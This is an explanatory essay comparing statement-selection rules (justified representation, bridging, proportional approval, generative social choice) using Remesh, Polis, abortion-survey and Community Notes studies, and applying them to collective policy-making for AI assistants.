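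### Justified representation

The basic guarantee is justified representation. Suppose n people vote on a set of statements and the organizers select k of them. A group has a claim to representation if it contains at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement. The selection provides justified representation if, in every such group, at least one member approves of at least one selected statement. The groups don't have to be segments or opinion groups, so nobody has to decide in advance which divisions matter.

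With 100 people and five places, a group needs 20 members to qualify for representation. Suppose 74 people approve only of statements A1 to A5, 20 approve only of B1 to B4, and 6 approve only of C. Ranking by total approval selects all five A statements. Ranking by lowest-segment agreement does the same if the segments are age bands with the same mix of opinions, because every A statement then has 74% support in every band. Neither method lowers a statement's score when a similar one is already on the list, so the fifth A statement ranks above the first B statement.

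Justified representation rules this list out, because the 20 people agree on B1 and the list includes nothing they approve of. At least one B statement must replace an A statement. The group of six is too small to qualify, and would do so only if the list had at least 17 places. Organizers could still choose A1, A2, A3, B1 and C, which would give everyone something they approve of, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

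The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If just one of the 20 also approved of A1, the list of five A statements would satisfy it, because the other 19 would be too few for the guarantee to cover. The list A1, B1, B2, B3, B4 also satisfies it, although it gives 74 people one place and 20 people four.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed a stricter version called balanced justified representation. It requires assigning each of n people to one of k selected statements, with the same number of people per statement. The assignment fails if at least n/k people all rate some statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. With yes-or-no votes, when n/k is 20, this means that 20 people who all approve of the same statement can't all be assigned statements they reject.

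The list with four B statements fails this test. Only 20 of the 74 people can be assigned to A1, which leaves 54 with statements they reject, although they all approve of A2. Two A statements would still leave 34 people with statements they reject, so the balanced version requires at least three A statements, as well as one B statement for the group of 20.

### How many people each rule left out

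Revel and colleagues used ten questions from two Remesh sessions held in 2024, each with about 300 people. For each question, they selected one set of eight comments by total approval, one by approval in whichever group liked the comment least (left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning participants), and one by a text classifier. The classifier rates qualities such as nuance, respect and curiosity from the wording alone.

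They then repeated each selection with the guarantee. Their algorithm adds the comment that the largest number of unrepresented people approve of, and repeats this until no group still has a claim to representation. It then fills the remaining places by score.

For six of the ten questions, the table shows the percentage of participants who approved of none of the eight comments. Asterisks mark the two questions that Hafid and colleagues later classified as controversial.

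| Question (shortened) | People | Total approval | Bridging | Bridging with guarantee | Text classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How has your experience of protests shaped your view of the right to assemble?* | 105 | 16% | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| What makes a protest appropriate?* | 307 | 25% | 28% | 9% | 3% |
| What makes a protest inappropriate? | 306 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Why have you not attended a protest? | 201 | 14% | 17% | 3% | 3% |
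| How could inappropriate protests be limited? | 303 | 12% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| How could appropriate protests be protected? | 305 | 15% | 13% | 0% | 4% |

Bridging left out a smaller share of people than total approval on six of the ten questions, the same share on one and a larger share on three. So its advantage by this measure is small and unreliable, though bridging aims for agreement across groups rather than reaching the most people.

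The guarantee reduced the total bridging score of the eight comments by only about 6% on average, because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy it and the rest could be the highest scorers. Revel and colleagues also proved a limit on this reduction. If the participants form γ groups, each agreeing on at least one comment, the highest-scoring list of k comments without the guarantee scores at most k/(k − γ) times as much as the highest-scoring list with it. With eight comments and two groups, the reduction is at most a quarter.

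Without such camps, or when there are few places, the total bridging score can fall much further. In one of their examples, 12 people form two camps of six and there are three places. Most of each camp approves of a comment that the other camp rejects, while one person from each camp approves of the same three other comments. Bridging selects those three because one in six people in each camp supports them, which leaves ten people without a selected comment they approve of. The guarantee requires two places to go to the camps' own comments, which have a bridging score of zero, so the total score falls by two-thirds.

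Much of the improvement in the Remesh data came from the algorithm rather than the guarantee itself. On a question about how administrators had handled the protests, the bridging list left out 23% of participants but still satisfied justified representation, because no single comment was approved by enough of them to entitle them to representation. The algorithm still reduced the figure to 2%, because it starts with the comments that the most participants approve of.

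### The 2026 comparison of selection rules

Hafid and colleagues tested more rules on the six questions in the table, using lists of different lengths. These rules included random selection, total approval, bridging across political groups, and a diversity rule that tries to match every unselected comment with a selected one that has similar votes. They also tested three proportional rules: one for justified representation, one for balanced justified representation, and their own DiverseBJR, which adds a preference for comments with different supporters.

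They used five measures:

- the share of people who approve of no selected comment
- the median of that share across political groups
- consensus, meaning the highest lowest-group agreement that any selected comment achieves
- the coverage gap, meaning how much the votes on the least-covered comment differ from those on the most similar selected one
- redundancy, meaning the share of selected comments that repeat the voting pattern of another

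No rule was best on all five. On the two controversial questions, the proportional rules reduced the number of unrepresented people fastest, and DiverseBJR usually did best with only two or three comments. Bridging did worse than the proportional rules but better than total approval, which did about as well as random selection or worse. On longer lists, the diversity rule sometimes beat the proportional rules. Bridging had the highest consensus, as its design implies, while the proportional rules had about the same consensus as total approval.

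Hafid and colleagues report that bridging consistently represented more people than total approval. Revel and colleagues' figures include exceptions, one of them on a controversial question. The difference could come from the length of the lists or from how each team grouped participants by politics. The ranking of the rules is tentative because there were only two controversial questions, and one of them had only 105 participants.

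Bridging had a different problem on the other four questions. Hafid and colleagues classified a question as consensual if five randomly chosen comments left out less than 5% of participants. On those questions, the eight bridging comments that Revel and colleagues selected left out between 10% and 17%. High-scoring comments seem to have repeatedly appealed to the same people, while a random list had more variety.

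Predicted votes may exaggerate this pattern. Both teams used Remesh's predictions and counted any probability above 50% as approval. If the model places people mainly along one line, it will predict that someone who rejects one popular comment rejects many others. Some selections also look odd. For the question about limiting inappropriate protests, the bridging list included a comment in favor of more police and another that called the question ridiculous. Revel and colleagues suggest the predictions may also favor longer comments, which would help explain why the text classifier did so well.

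To check that their results didn't depend on predictions, Hafid and colleagues repeated the experiment with complete votes from an online UK citizens' assembly. About 200 people had discussed nine policy questions in small groups. The researchers used 174 groups of five, in which everyone had rated all five opinions. The proportional rules again represented more people than ranking by total approval did, except when the list had only one place, because the statement with the most approval then always leaves out the fewest people.

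This replication did not test bridging, because the public data lacked the political labels needed to compute it. Choosing from five opinions is also much easier than choosing from 300. The evidence that bridging represents fewer people than proportional rules therefore still depends on predicted votes.

### Guarantees when most votes are missing

A list of statements can satisfy justified representation in a vote matrix filled with predictions but fail it for the actual participants. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) avoid predictions by choosing which statements each new participant sees.

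Their method builds on proportional approval voting. Each person adds 1 point to a list's score for the first statement on it that they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Suppose a list has five statements, and 51 people approve of one set of statements while 49 approve of another. Choosing by total approval would fill all five places from the first set. Under the proportional score, a fifth statement from that set would add only 51/5 = 10.2 points, while the first from the other set would add 49. The highest-scoring list has three statements from the larger group's set and two from the smaller group's.

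Lists with the highest score satisfy extended justified representation. Under this stronger guarantee, if at least 2n/k people agree on two statements, at least one of these people must approve of two selected statements. The same applies to 3n/k people and three statements, and so on.

If organizers decide in advance which statements each person will see, they may need an impossible number of voters. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some list lengths, the number of voters needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would multiply the voters needed by about 2,000. Their adaptive method instead shows new voters the most promising statements so far, and replaces a listed statement when the votes indicate that another would raise the score.

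The researchers simulated this on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters, each of whom voted on 20 statements. The better version of the method reached a score that certifies extended justified representation in 83% of the runs. Total approval missed that score in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. The simulation filled in missing votes with predictions, but a live consultation would collect real votes.

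Before running the test, the researchers removed statements with more than 60% approval, since statements that nearly everyone approves of make the guarantee trivial. They suggest that organizers might do the same to learn about more than the uncontroversial opinions. In a project looking for common ground, however, this filter would remove the statements the project is trying to find.

To use the method, a platform would have to control which statements people see and stop accepting new ones early enough for people to vote on them. The method would suit Remesh's self-paced dialogues better than its live ones, where everyone answers at once and there are few earlier votes to learn from.

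### Five statements about abortion

The *Generative Social Choice* project was part of the same OpenAI grant program as the Collective Dialogues team and Energize AI. Fish and colleagues used a language model to write a short list of statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the population, rather than looking for one position that everyone could accept.

Their process uses the model to predict how a person would rate a new statement, given that person's survey answers, and to write a statement that a group of a given size would rate highly. With 100 people and five places on the list, the process looks for the statement with the highest possible minimum rating among some group of 20 people. It adds that statement to the list, removes the 20 people who like it most, and repeats with the remaining 80. If the model performed both tasks perfectly, the list would certainly satisfy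 balanced justified representation, even compared with statements nobody had written yet.

On a seven-point scale, the model's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, though it ordered two differently rated cases correctly 87% of the time. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), proves that a weaker guarantee holds for imperfect models and that this guarantee loosens as their errors grow.

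In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and generated five statements. Three were clearly in favor of abortion rights, one was clearly against, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one rated it below "well".

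These are real ratings from people whose answers had not shaped the statements, so they are stronger evidence than predicted votes. But the advantage over a simpler method was small. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings.

The researchers also looked for groups that the list had neglected. The largest was five people who felt that a statement from the GPT-4o list, calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases, captured their view exceptionally well. None of them had given their assigned statement the top rating. A group needed 20 people to have a claim, so this did not violate the guarantee. Even a rule designed for representation can leave people with an intense but uncommon position without a statement of their own.

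### Notes that never appear

Community Notes is a large-scale example of a platform that requires agreement across a political divide. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analyzed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. In all 13 countries studied, the axis in the Community Notes model matched the main political divide on X. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of the axis, and nearly 95% of those on posts by Democrats were on the other.

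Only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading ever appeared. The model rejected about 3% as unhelpful and left the other 85% undecided. Notes about elections did worse than average in all four elections the researchers studied:

| Election | Share of election notes shown | Share of all notes shown in the same period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
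| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system systematically fails to moderate polarizing content, because such content rarely produces the agreement the model requires.

A low rate doesn't prove that X withheld good notes, since notes about elections may more often be partisan or wrong. But individual cases show that X does withhold some good notes. In June 2026, a false rumor spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but X showed none of them because raters could not agree even on verifiable facts.

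In a simulation, researchers can tell good notes from bad ones because they decide which are which. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes in their simulated data. The fraction depends on how they assumed people rate.

Some Community Notes on X appear and then disappear as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the algorithm without raters whose views differed from the note's, and the estimated helpfulness of the notes that had disappeared rose more than that of notes that had stayed up. Opposition from those raters therefore seems to have helped remove the notes. A bridging rule should work this way if the objections are sound, but it is a problem if they are merely partisan.

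### Penalties for disagreeing with the outcome

Since September 2022, Community Notes has also scored raters on how often their ratings match a note's final status. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this discouraged people with minority views.

Researchers estimated every rater's factor week by week and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained moved closer to the center, and their average distance from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Controversial posts also received fewer notes relative to other posts. The researchers conclude that people adjusted their ratings to match the expected outcome.

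Other changes could explain part of this. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, many new raters joined, and each person's factor depends on everyone else's ratings. The researchers compared existing raters with people who joined after the change and found that the existing raters had shifted more. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoint matched the note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This fits with people conforming, but it would also happen if they had started judging notes more on their merits.

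Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint and generosity. A rater who often disagrees with the majority could then keep their influence. In the researchers' tests, the weighted model also predicted new ratings better than the existing algorithm.

### From fact-checks to rules for AI

As with Community Notes, any bridging rule with a cutoff will pass fewer items on subjects that divide the groups, so the final list will cover those subjects less than participants did. A policy selected this way could cover sources and disclaimers in detail but omit the hardest questions.

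The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the Remesh dialogues. Raters on X choose which notes to judge, often during a political fight. Remesh participants were paid to answer set questions, and facilitators could reword a clause after hearing objections. The vaccine policy also had support in every party, which suggests that people can sometimes agree on specific rules even when the subject is divisive.

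The rate at which election notes fail to pass a bridging rule is a poor guide to how often bridging would reject good policy proposals. Blocking an accurate note is a mistake, because the post was false whatever the raters thought, but if half the public rejects a policy on moral grounds, leaving the matter open may be the best available result.

The evidence about penalties applies only to platforms that reward people for agreeing with the outcome. Neither Remesh nor Aligned's published code does this. The same evidence strengthens the case for counting everyone's ratings, as Aligned does.

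### When an assistant can follow only one rule

A list that represents everyone can include contradictory positions. The five abortion statements do, which is useful in a summary of public opinion, but a single law could not enact them all. In its account of the grant program, OpenAI acknowledges a tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions when a group has to make one decision.

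Proportional guarantees offer almost no help with such a decision. With one place to fill, n/k equals n, so a group must include the whole population to have a claim to representation. Any choice satisfies justified representation unless everyone approves of some option and nobody approves of the one selected.

A single clause that nearly everyone likes can satisfy justified representation, even in a policy with many clauses, which seems more promising because different groups could each get a clause on the subject they care about. The vaccine policy had 12 clauses, so a group needed about 8.3% of the voters to have a claim to representation. Its most popular clause had 95% support, so at most 5% of voters had no clause they approved of. That was too few to have a claim, so the policy satisfied justified representation whatever the other 11 clauses were.

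The wars and conflicts policy passes for the same reason, with 15 clauses and 94% support for the most popular one. Yet some participants in these dialogues strongly opposed any restriction on what an assistant may answer. Justified representation would count them as represented if they approved of a clause about something else. It gives groups a place on the list but no power to remove a clause they object to, so it can't replace the veto that a bridging rule gives to a group with its own segment.

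Fish and colleagues avoid this problem by having each statement express a complete viewpoint. They warn that if statements covered only parts of a viewpoint, their method would tend to select vague, inoffensive ones. Complete viewpoints are harder to turn into a policy, though, because they are more likely to conflict.

An assistant can sometimes follow different rules for different people. For example, it could omit health warnings for users who say they are fasting for religious reasons and give them to everyone else. This works when the disagreement is about how the assistant should treat the person asking, but not when one side objects to what the assistant does for others, as with people who want it to refuse everyone's requests for fabricated news.

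Proportional selection fits more easily into an earlier stage, where contradictions do no harm. When the Collective Dialogues team chose responses for GPT-4, it could have reserved some places for groups that the top-ranked responses left out, so that facilitators and experts would see those groups' proposals before drafting a compromise. The Remesh tests suggest that this would take only one or two places per question. A group as small as 6% of the participants would still not be guaranteed a place unless the list were long.
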